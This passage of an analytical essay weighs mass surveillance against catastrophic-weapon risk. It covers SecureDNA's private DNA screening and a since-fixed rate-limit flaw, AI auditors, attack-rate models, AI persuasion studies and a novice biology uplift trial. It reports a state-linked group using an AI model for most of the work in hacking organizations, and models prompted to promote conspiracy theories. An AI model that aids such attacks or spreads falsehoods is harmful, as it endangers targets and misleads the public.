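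Research on ordinary political violence gives the idea some support. For its 2017 report *Journey to Extremism in Africa*, the United Nations Development Programme interviewed people who had joined violent extremist groups. Among those who had joined voluntarily, 71 per cent named a government action, such as the killing or arrest of a relative or friend, as the event that finally led them to join. Recruits have a reason to blame the government, but a study of attacks in Northern Ireland also supports the idea. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British security measures there and found that only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a lower risk of new attacks. In Chechnya, however, Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter in villages that Russian forces had shelled, compared with similar villages they had not shelled.

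This evidence concerns killings, arrests and military force, whose effects may differ from those of a camera around the neck. It also concerns people who wanted to win a war or drive out a government, very few of whom wanted to end civilization. The evidence from the groups closest to Bostrom's description is mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led Al-Qaeda, spent three years in Egyptian prisons and said that guards tortured him there, but he had become a militant long before his arrest. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. The evidence makes it plausible that brutal policing would add to the apocalyptic residual, but it doesn't show how much, or whether surveillance without brutality would add to it at all.

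Even a small effect could matter because the system would flag so many innocent people. If one in a thousand of those 8 million people became a plotter, the number of plotters would double from 8,000 to 16,000, and a system that stopped 99 per cent of attackers would miss 160 instead of 80. That is still far better than letting all 8,000 original plotters go ahead, and repression would have to multiply the number of attackers a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. But if the system stopped only half of all attackers, doubling their number would be enough to cancel it. The Ye Wenjie effect is therefore a much stronger objection to harsh, unreliable policing than to nearly perfect policing, which nobody has yet built. However, if a single successful attack were fatal, even 80 misses would be too many.

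### Bostrom's two replies

Bostrom accepts that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky, even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that cameras in every home, even if officials used them lawfully for years, would be hard to dismantle and would give too much power to anyone who later misused them. Technical safeguards might reduce the danger, and Bostrom offers two reasons why the risk might not rule out building the system.

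One argument for building a mass surveillance system early is that a careful project, begun while the world is calm, might prevent a worse one. If governments wait until attackers have destroyed a city, they may build the system in a panic, with fewer safeguards and worse people in charge. Suppose a panicked project has a 50 per cent chance of ending in tyranny. A careful one has a 5 per cent chance if no crisis comes, and 20 per cent if a crisis tempts the government to remove the safeguards. If the chance of a crisis is 20 per cent, the risk of tyranny is 10 per cent from waiting and 8 per cent from building early. If the chance of a crisis is 10 per cent, the risks are 5 per cent and 6.5 per cent. On these invented figures, building early reduces the risk of tyranny only if the chance of a crisis is above about one in seven, unless the system also prevents the crisis.

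The reply therefore works only if a crisis is fairly likely and the safeguards would hold during one. The second condition is hard to guarantee, because a frightened government could expand an existing network much faster than it could build one. Bostrom himself notes that even a system that worked as intended might inspire others to build versions without its democratic safeguards. He also thinks the political will for strong preventive action may never appear without spectacular warnings. If so, governments are least likely to start a careful project in calm periods, when it would be safest. They could still use those periods to agree on legal limits for an emergency, which would make a project started in panic less dangerous without creating cameras that could be misused.

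Bostrom also replies that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in exchange for protection. This is correct in principle, but whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the size of each risk and how bad each outcome would be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century that an easily made weapon would devastate civilization, and that the Panopticon would stop it in 60 per cent of cases. The system then removes six percentage points of risk. If it adds three points of risk of permanent tyranny, it is worth having if permanent tyranny is less than twice as bad as devastation. If the chance of devastation is only 2 per cent, the system removes 1.2 points, and permanent tyranny would have to be less than 40 per cent as bad as devastation.

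Permanent tyranny may well be worse than the disaster. The survivors of a disaster that killed 15 per cent of people, Bostrom's threshold, could rebuild, as Europeans did after the Black Death killed a larger share of them. Nobody could rebuild under a tyranny that never ended. The case for surveillance would be stronger if the weapon threatened everybody's life, and weaker if other measures had already removed much of the risk. If clean air and DNA screening had cut the 10 per cent risk to 4 per cent, the Panopticon would remove only 2.4 points while adding the same three points of risk of tyranny.

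Both replies are easier to defend for a small system than for a universal one, and the two sides nearly agree about small systems. Tabarrok grants that moderate policing of the riskiest technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could bring real gains. His main worry is that it would restrain harmless users but not dangerous ones. A ban on laser enrichment of uranium, for example, would stop General Electric from using the method for peaceful power, but probably not North Korea from using it for bombs. A narrow system would also flag far fewer innocent people. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, watching only the million people with the relevant skills would flag 1,000 innocent people, compared with 8 million if everyone were watched. But a narrow system would protect civilization only as long as making the weapon required a specialist.

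## The case for monitoring that reveals little

A security system can also become less dangerous if it checks as many people as before but gives its operators much less information. When a trained dog sniffs suitcases at an airport and finds no explosives, its handler learns nothing else about what the passengers have packed. Supporters of a middle position between Bostrom and his critics want monitoring for weapons to work like this. They claim that good design can make prevention less intrusive but can't replace it.

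### Structured transparency

The bomb-sniffing dog is an example from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which turned an idea named by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler into a general framework. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a rule set in advance about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. The secret ballot, a very old example, lets everybody learn the totals without revealing how any individual voted.

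Three problems make such rules hard to enforce. Once somebody has shared information, the recipient can copy it and use it for something else. It is hard to share one fact without sharing others, so a customer who proves her age with a driving licence also reveals everything else on the card. Finally, an inspector who makes sure that nobody misuses the information has to see it, so somebody has to check that the inspector doesn't misuse it either.

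Trask and colleagues think that these problems are less fundamental than they look, because modern cryptography lets people do calculations on data they cannot read. They divide structured transparency into five elements:

- Input privacy means that people can process information without seeing it, as a postal worker delivers a sealed letter.
- Output privacy means that whoever receives the result cannot work backwards to the data. A hospital could release the average weight of newborn babies without letting anyone infer the weight of a particular baby.
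- Input verification means that the recipient can check where the data came from, or that it has a certain property. A signature on a letter does this, and so would a digital proof that a customer is over 18 that left out her name.
- Output verification means that the recipient can check that whoever processed the data did so correctly, as a tax auditor checks a company's accounts.
- Flow governance means that everyone with a legitimate interest in the information has a guarantee that its use will stay as agreed. A safe-deposit box that opens only with two people's keys gives this kind of guarantee.

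The framework covers only how to enforce a rule. Trask and colleagues leave open what the rule should be, because communities with different values will disagree about it. They also admit that nobody can fully solve the copying problem, since anyone entitled to a result can always pass it on.

### Checking a DNA order without reading it

Companies that make DNA to order would rather not show their customers' orders to outsiders, because a sequence may be a valuable trade secret. The people who keep the list of dangerous sequences don't want to share it either, since it could help an attacker. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that compares orders with the list while keeping each side's information from the other.

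Sherman, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, worked out the details partly from SecureDNA's source code. The DNA company's computer converts each short piece of the order into a number, always the same number for the same piece. It disguises the number by raising it to a random power and sends the result to several key servers. Each server applies its share of a secret key to the disguised number. The company's computer combines the replies and removes the disguise, leaving a scrambled version of the piece that nobody could have produced without the key. The computer then looks up the scrambled piece in a database of hazards that SecureDNA has scrambled with the same key, and the database returns a yes or a no.

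An example with small numbers shows why this works. Suppose that everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. A dangerous piece of DNA has the number 3 and the secret key is 4, so its entry in the database is 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. When a customer orders this piece, the company picks 5 as its random power and sends out 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13. Two key servers hold the shares 1 and 3, which add up to the key. One returns 13¹ = 13, and the other returns 13³ = 2,197, which leaves 12. The company multiplies the replies to get 156, which leaves 18. It then raises 18 to the power 9, which in this arithmetic undoes the power 5, and gets 12. The database contains 12, so the order is a match, although the key servers received only 13 and the database received only 12. With numbers this small, anybody could find the key by trying every possibility, but the real system uses numbers far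 too large for that.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | The order, and whether it matches a hazard | The list |
| Operators of the key servers | Disguised numbers, and how many each company sends | The order and the list |
| Operator of the database | Scrambled pieces, and which of them match | The readable order and the readable list |
| Curator of the list | The readable list | The orders |

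A match does not have to block an order, because a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. A biosafety officer can give her a digital permit that lists the sequences she may have, and she confirms that the permit is hers with a one-time code from a small device.

SecureDNA limits how many pieces a company can check in 24 hours and regularly changes which variants of each hazard are in the database, to stop a patient user from reconstructing the list by trial and error. Sherman and colleagues found that somebody who controlled a corrupt key server could get around the limit by posing as an honest company and using its allowance to search the list. They considered the risk low, and the developers fixed the flaw in a later version. The cryptography was sound, but the key servers could not reliably verify who was contacting them, and a mathematical proof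 of privacy covers only the parts of a system that have been described mathematically.

SecureDNA has been running since late 2022. Baum and colleagues report using it to screen 67 million base pairs (letters of the genetic code) of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security lists it as a free tool that flags matches of 30 base pairs or more. The biotechnology company Asimov has a help page, *SecureDNA Scanner*, that explains how its customers can run the tool from inside their design software. These sources show that SecureDNA is in use, but not what share of the world's orders it screens. As with other screening, an attacker could avoid it by using a supplier that does not screen, or by buying a synthesis machine, which Sherman and colleagues say costs less than $50,000.

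### AI monitors that erase most of what they record

DNA orders are unusually easy to check in private because the check only has to determine whether a piece of the order matches an entry on a list. No such list can describe everything someone might do to prepare an attack, so a system that monitors activity has to interpret what it records. At present, that means letting an AI model process the recordings unencrypted. Fully encrypted computation is possible in theory, but Trask and colleagues noted in 2020 that it required heavy computation even for simple tasks.

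Nielsen asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He offers the idea as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would protect people only if good actors built all the powerful systems.

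Nielsen gives two reasons for hope, though he does not offer a design. First, most surveillance agencies have developed with little outside oversight or competition, and they rarely divide the work among people with different motives, so designers have hardly tried some obvious improvements. Second, he is surprised by how little harm technology companies seem to have done with their data, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the average citizen. This reason is weaker, because Apple cannot put him in prison. He also thinks surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which makes it hard to see where competition would come from. Several firms could compete to build or audit the monitors, but a country normally has only one government that can arrest people based on the results.

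Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* is more concrete. Suppose one laboratory wants to convince another that it is not working on a certain kind of pathogen, without opening all its files. They hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through the first laboratory's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then writes a report that answers the questions and estimates how much anyone tried to mislead it. Both laboratories receive the report, and the auditor's servers delete the data.

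In a related design, an AI model inside a sealed computer system compares a public institution's claims with its internal records, then releases its findings but not the records. Forethought mentions the scandal over the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, which led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, as the sort of harm that closer oversight could have prevented.

These designs are meant for institutions, and Forethought does not propose using them on whole populations. The AI auditor also requires both sides to agree to it. Forethought describes confidential monitoring as technically difficult, because the most useful versions would have to be extremely reliable, and suggests starting with legal audits, financial audits and supply chains. One of its first projects would be a system that can tell whether the data it examines comes from a real organization or a counterfeit one.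 That ability would be essential against a weapon-maker, who could show the auditor a false set of laboratory records.

Extending the idea to individuals would raise a further problem, because people's privacy would depend on the accuracy of an AI model as much as on the encryption. Suppose that everyone wore a monitor that erased its recordings unless the model suspected the wearer of building a weapon. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people a day, the rate already considered for the Panopticon, and its errors fell at random, it would disclose a recording of about 31 per cent of innocent people within a year. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, the figure would be less than 0.04 per cent.

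Erasing the rest can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Ten seconds of video may show a woman mixing chemicals, while the hour before shows her opening a school science kit. If the monitor has deleted that hour, she has lost her best defence, and nobody can check later which real plots the monitor missed. Keeping everything, however, gives a future government an archive of everybody's life. One compromise would be to store encrypted recordings for 30 days and split the key among several independent bodies, one of which represents suspects. She could then ask them to recover the earlier hour, but anyone who gained control of enough of those bodies could watch a month of everyone's recordings.

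### Who writes the list, and who can change it

In SecureDNA, a curator decides which sequences go on the list of hazards. The SecureDNA Foundation creates the secret key, issues the digital certificates on which all the others depend, and distributes the software. Splitting the key among several servers makes it harder for one dishonest operator to read the orders or the list, but the curator still decides what the list contains. The developers told Sherman and colleagues that they rely heavily on using unpublished software to watch for suspicious behaviour. They have a good reason to keep it private, since attackers would study it, but outsiders therefore have to trust them.

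Outsiders can still test how well screening works without seeing the list. NIST, the American standards agency, has run monthly tests with SecureDNA and two other organizations since August 2025, according to its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Each participating DNA company receives 1,000 sequences, including 200 known hazards and 200 known to be harmless. It marks the ones its screening would flag and sends back its answers for scoring.

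A test like this is good at finding hazards that the screening misses but poor at finding entries that should not be on the list. If someone secretly added an entry that flagged one harmless sequence in a million, perhaps to find out who was working on a rival's gene, the chance that any of the 200 harmless test sequences would trigger it would be about 0.02 per cent. An AI monitor would present the same difficulty. Testers could set up a fake weapons workshop to see whether the alarm went off, but they would not discover that the monitor also reported opposition meetings unless they thought to test it with one.

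Output verification could help here. Independent reviewers could examine the list or the AI model in secret, and every device could then prove that it was running the version they had approved, so the operators could no longer change it unnoticed. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, and might reasonably hesitate to consent to rules it was not allowed to read.

Another safeguard is to require several bodies to approve each change. Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper change and a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a proper one. If three must agree, an improper change passes about 0.9 per cent of the time and a proper one about 99 per cent. If all five must agree, an improper change passes once in 100,000 times, but 41 per cent of proper changes fail, including urgent ones such as adding a new pathogen. These figures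 no longer hold if one government can pressure all five bodies, because the bodies are then not independent and having five is hardly better than having one.

These safeguards matter because a system that detects one forbidden thing can usually be retargeted to detect another. The cryptography for private matching works equally well for any list. *PrivaMatch* (2024) describes a way to compare suspects' encrypted DNA profiles with a sample from a crime scene. That may be a good use, but a police state could use the same kind of matching to identify people who had handled a banned leaflet.

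In 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded to its online storage against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Cryptography would hide the list from users, and would hide their photos from Apple unless an account had about 30 matches. Apple also promised to use only entries supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two separate jurisdictions. Critics objected that governments would demand the addition of other images. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 without launching the system, so no government had retargeted it. But despite the unusually careful safeguards, Apple had come to share its critics' worry, and its director of user privacy later wrote that scanning for one type of content could enable bulk surveillance.

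Some monitors are much easier to retarget than others. A dog trained to find explosives needs new training before it can find anything else. SecureDNA can search for a new sequence as soon as its curator adds one, but it can only search DNA orders. An AI monitor that follows instructions in ordinary language could switch from weapons to political meetings if somebody changed one sentence of those instructions. This is a problem for anyone who wants protection against black balls that nobody has imagined yet, because a monitor flexible enough to recognize a new weapon could also be used to find almost anything a ruler dislikes.

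### The power to act on a match

Supporters of structured transparency could say that it removes the conflict between privacy and security. This is nearly true for DNA orders, since an honest customer gives up almost no privacy. Limited disclosure would also prevent some of the abuses people fear from the High-tech Panopticon. Officials could not browse recordings for blackmail material, and people who trusted the system would have less reason to censor themselves.

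But a government does not need much information to oppress people. One gigabyte could hold a yes or no for each of the world's 8 billion people, which would be enough to list everyone who had attended a banned religious service. Limiting what the monitoring reveals can even remove a check on injustice, because an officer who sees only the word "match" does not learn the circumstances that might have persuaded them to leave the suspect alone.

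Two systems that disclose the same amount can therefore be very different to live under. When a DNA company finds a match, it can refuse the order, and the customer can explain herself or apply for a permit, whereas the Panopticon can send armed police. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and say that anyone who describes an information flow as ideal should have to answer "ideal for whom?"

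The same tools could make a security agency more accountable. An AI auditor could read the agency's confidential logs and tell the public whether every search was for a permitted purpose, without revealing whom the agency searched. Since confidential tools could also help a small clique seize power, as Forethought warns, the people who run the monitors may need this inspection more than anyone else. But if the auditor found that the agency had secretly added opposition meetings to its list, this would protect nobody unless a court or legislature could make the agency remove them.

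## How many people could and would cause mass destruction

Bostrom's guess of one undeterrable person in a million and Deutsch's guess of one dangerous person in 100 million both leave out ability. A person who wants to destroy a city endangers it only if he knows how, can get what he needs and makes no fatal mistake. The need for intrusive prevention therefore depends on how many people have both the will and the means, and on how fast the means are spreading.

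### The attack rate

In a simple model, the expected number of catastrophes per year is the number of people capable of an attack, times the chance that any one of them attempts it in a given year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. With a million capable people, a 1 in 10 million chance that each attempts an attack in a given year, and a 10 per cent success rate, the result is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/10 = 0.01 a year, or one catastrophe a century. If an easier technique raises the number of capable people to 100 million, the result rises to one a year, even if each person is no more likely to attempt an attack or to succeed.

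Halving any of the three numbers halves the rate, so persuading half of all would-be attackers to give up would delay a catastrophe, even if it barely changed the eventual outcome.

The number of capable people can grow much faster than human motives are likely to change. With 10,000 capable people and the other two numbers unchanged, civilization would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years without a catastrophe if the group never grew. If the group doubled every five years, that would fall to about 50 years, and if it doubled every year, to about 12. With yearly doubling, making everybody ten times less likely to attempt an attack would add only about three years.

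### Sotos's model of civilizations that fall silent

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos uses nearly the same model to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. He suggests that civilizations develop biotechnology before they can settle other planets, and that somebody then uses it to destroy their own civilization.

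In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and P is the chance that each of them uses it in a given year, whether from hatred, folly or incompetence. The first use always ends civilization, so the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

To estimate E, Sotos looked for people who might be able to exploit a future discovery in genetics. He searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.56 million authors' names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He had no comparable source for P, so the table uses two of the values he tried.

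| People with the means (E) | Median survival if P is one in ten million | Median survival if P is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 690 years | 69,000 years |
| 180,000 | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1.56 million | 4.4 years | 440 years |

The lower rows are not forecasts. Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms, and if only one attempt in a hundred worked, every figure in the table would be a hundred times longer. But the risk in the early years can be serious even when the median is long. With 10,000 people and a P of one in ten million, there is a 1 per cent chance that civilization ends within ten years.

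Sotos also notes that the model fails if somebody learns the skill in order to attack, because the calculation treats attackers as a random sample of people who happen to have the skill. For that person P is 1, and civilization ends as soon as he is ready, however peaceful everybody else is.

An earlier model by J. Cooper, which Sotos set out to generalize, looks more hopeful because its civilizations last 8,000 years on average. As Sotos describes it, the model starts with 10 billion people, growing by 2 per cent a year, and each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. That implies roughly 1,000 releases a year at the start, so the first would probably come within a day and nearly everybody would soon be dead. Cooper's civilizations last so long because he counts them as alive until fewer than 4,000 people remain, and a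 few hundred thousand survivors would produce an attacker only once every few decades. By Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent, such a civilization would be devastated almost immediately.

### How rarely intent and competence coincide

If one person in a million has the will to cause mass destruction, one in 10,000 has the skill, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of people alive with both is 0.8. If an easier technique gives the skill to one person in 100, the number rises to 80.

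The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo probably came closer than any other private group to having both the ability and the will to cause mass destruction. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war, and the sect had plenty of money, its own laboratories and trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but caused no known deaths. Its attacks with a nerve agent killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for their 2011 report *Aum Shinrikyo*, attributed the biological failures partly to a lack of hands-on knowledge, which is hard to get from written instructions.

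Al-Qaeda also began work on biological weapons before 2001, but as far as anyone knows it never produced a usable one. It used hijacked airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, and only a handful killed more than 1,000 people.

This record gives some support to the view that Bostrom exaggerates the danger. Most terrorists want something they could not get from a ruined civilization, such as their own state or a change of policy, so they do not belong to the apocalyptic residual. But the record comes from a period when mass destruction was difficult. Aum's biological attacks failed because its members lacked skill, and an easier technology would have removed that obstacle.

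Skilled people sometimes become attackers too. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before he could stand trial, and a review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive. The sender advised the recipients to take penicillin, so he or she was probably not trying to kill as many people as possible.

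Airline pilots offer a rough check on the attempt rate, because they are screened professionals who could kill many people at any time. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed passenger flights in Namibia in 2013 and in the French Alps in 2015, and several other cases are disputed. If an average of about 200,000 airline pilots worked each year over the past three decades, those two cases alone amount to one per three million pilot-years. A suicidal pilot who kills 150 people may not want to kill millions, so the comparison probably overstates the danger from biologists. Even so, a guess of one attempt per ten million person-years does not seem absurdly high.

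### Whether conversation can shrink the group

Better reasoning could lower the attempt rate if it changed the minds of potential attackers. The most relevant experiments are on belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which lasted about eight minutes on average. For some participants, the model responded to their particular evidence and tried to change their minds. A control group talked with it about something unrelated.

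In the first of two main experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. This was a reduction of about 20 per cent from the starting level. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. When the researchers followed up after ten days and two months, average belief had not significantly recovered.

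These are the figures as first published, and the paper has since been corrected. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a news release about a notice in *Science*, the authors found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently between the paper and the published analysis. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports the authors' view that the findings hold up in a reanalysis. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months.

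Later experiments make it less likely that the result was a fluke. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect held up under most of them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect also appeared when people thought they were talking to a human. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. The chatbot could counter these theories even though few facts had yet come out. Much of this work comes from overlapping teams, but *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), which also reports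 a reduction, comes from a separate group in the Netherlands and Germany.

None of these experiments recruited people who were planning mass murder. The participants agreed to discuss their beliefs in a survey, which a secretive attacker would have good reason to avoid. The researchers measured only what people said they believed, and someone who stops believing in a plot may still hate the supposed plotters. The effect was also weakest where it would matter most, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. For them it was only 5.8 points, with a margin of error that nearly reached zero. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that short dialogues also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are closer to the ideas that have motivated some killers. But a person who wants to kill everyone may not hold any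 false belief that a chatbot could correct.

The same method can also make beliefs worse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models told to argue for the theory changed beliefs substantially, as did models told to argue against it, and people who heard the case for the theory trusted AI more afterwards. But a later correction undid the damage, and telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at spreading the theory. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote it, though somebody who wanted to recruit attackers would not choose a model that refused.

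If AI dialogue persuaded a quarter of all would-be attackers to give up, which is a very optimistic assumption, one catastrophe a century would become one every 133 years. If the number of capable people then grew tenfold, there would be one every 13 years. Persuasion is worth trying because it is cheap and restricts nobody's liberty, but it could not keep up with a quickly spreading technology.

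### Whether AI makes more people capable

AI could increase the number of people capable of mass destruction by teaching novices what specialists know. The best models already outperform experts on some biology tests, which suggests that it might. However, a model that can answer a virologist's written questions may be much less useful to a beginner doing lab work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and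 the AI companies' safety filters were off.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching somebody do it.

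If AI had raised the number of capable people by the same factor of 1.4, one catastrophe a century would become one every 71 years. At the top of the range, it would become one every 38 years. Neither change is trivial, but both are much smaller than the uncertainty about motive, which spans a factor of 100 in Sotos's examples.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the core tasks. The organizers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish them, and because so few did, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The low completion rates are also less reassuring than they look, because nine of the 153 beginners still finished the core tasks in at most 156 hours of laboratory time, five of them without AI. But the organizers had supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work. A real attacker would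 have to find his own materials and join the steps together without attracting attention.

The models in the trial are also out of date. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, so the trial's result gives some reason to think these safeguards were not yet needed. But participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks, and developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They add that people are getting better at using AI, and that newer tools designed for biology make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

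Novices may not benefit the most from AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers were already skilled, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. In the attack-rate model, this kind of help increases the number of attempts each capable person makes, and perhaps their success rate, but not the number of capable people.

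Developers can block dangerous requests, but this works only while attackers depend on models that the developers control. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anybody can download and modify, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The lag could be longer for dangerous biology if open developers left the relevant material out of their training data. Otherwise, a safeguard on a closed model would give society about four months to prepare, which would help with fixing software and adding new sequences to DNA screening lists but is probably too short for stockpiling masks.

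### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Nielsen uses the term "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the view that humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make it "near-inevitable that civilization will be extinguished", even if policing and global governance remain as limited as they are now. He calls this a rough converse of the vulnerable world hypothesis and thinks there is a continuum of positions between them.

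Bostrom's and Nielsen's hypotheses could both be true. A technology that was almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity would prove Bostrom right without proving Nielsen wrong, because civilization would survive. A technology that gave civilization a 50% chance of extinction would also be consistent with Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, because extinction would not be nearly inevitable. A person could therefore accept that hypothesis and still want a great deal of protection.

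Nielsen says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life. He thought scientists should pursue basic research aggressively and governments should restrict only plainly harmful applications, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. He now doubts that this policy can be right forever. He has also noticed that many technology enthusiasts refuse to discuss whether a cheap and simple method of mass destruction could exist, which lets them assume a friendly world without arguing for it.

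No ordinary experiment could settle whether the Friendly World Hypothesis is true. Somebody could refute it by inventing a cheap technology that destroyed civilization, but the answer would come too late to be useful, and it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis also covers every technology people might ever develop, in every combination, which is far more than anyone could test.

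Evidence can still make a friendly world more or less plausible. Aum's failures and the difficulty novices had in the laboratory both count in its favour, because they suggest that practical skill is a real barrier. Nielsen adds that people will probably never discover most possible technologies, since there are far too many combinations of materials and information to search. A recipe for ruin might therefore exist without anyone ever finding it.

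However, the energy in a nuclear weapon is cheap, even though the weapon itself is expensive. Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000, and that one modern American bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne to develop and build, in 2023 prices. No law of physics therefore makes destruction on this scale expensive. A danger can also seem absurd until people understand the science behind it, as with the fire on Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand.

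An easy means of destruction could exist even though none has destroyed us yet. Some people argue that it would have done so already. For example, they say that if ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches, were easy to make, it would have formed by chance at some point in the Earth's history. Nielsen finds this reasonable as far as it goes, but billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange water molecules. Somebody who understood water deeply could find the dangerous ones without trying the rest.

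Years without an attack are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. With a million capable people and the rates in the first example, any given decade has a 90 per cent chance of passing without a catastrophe, so a quiet decade would barely distinguish a safe world from one that suffers a civilization-destroying catastrophe about once a century. If 100 million people had the means, the chance of a quiet decade at the same rates would be about one in 22,000. A quiet decade would then be strong evidence that attempts were much rarer or much less successful than the example assumes, but a society could get this evidence only by first letting the technology spread to 100 million people.

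Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with each new generation of AI models would be a much safer test. If the share of novices who completed the core tasks rose from 5 to 50 per cent, people would learn that lack of skill was no longer much of a barrier, possibly before anyone had taken advantage of that.

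## Whether warnings come in time and lead to action

If a repeat of the laboratory trial showed novices suddenly succeeding, somebody would have to respond to that warning. The response could fail because people don't see the danger, disagree about how serious it is, or agree that it is serious but still do nothing.

Better reasoning directly helps a society notice a danger and agree about it. It leads to action only through institutions that have the power to act and people who have a reason to use that power. But by speeding up the first two steps, it can leave those institutions more time to act. Suppose a weapon will become easy to make in ten years, and a society needs three years to notice the danger, three to agree about it and six to act. Protection would arrive two years late. If AI tools halved the time needed to notice and agree, protection would arrive a year early, even if the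 institutions acted no faster. If acting took eleven years, protection would be late even if everybody noticed the danger and agreed about it immediately.

### Forecasting by people and by AI

Researchers measure forecasting skill by asking people for probabilities and waiting to see what happens. They call the people with the best records superforecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

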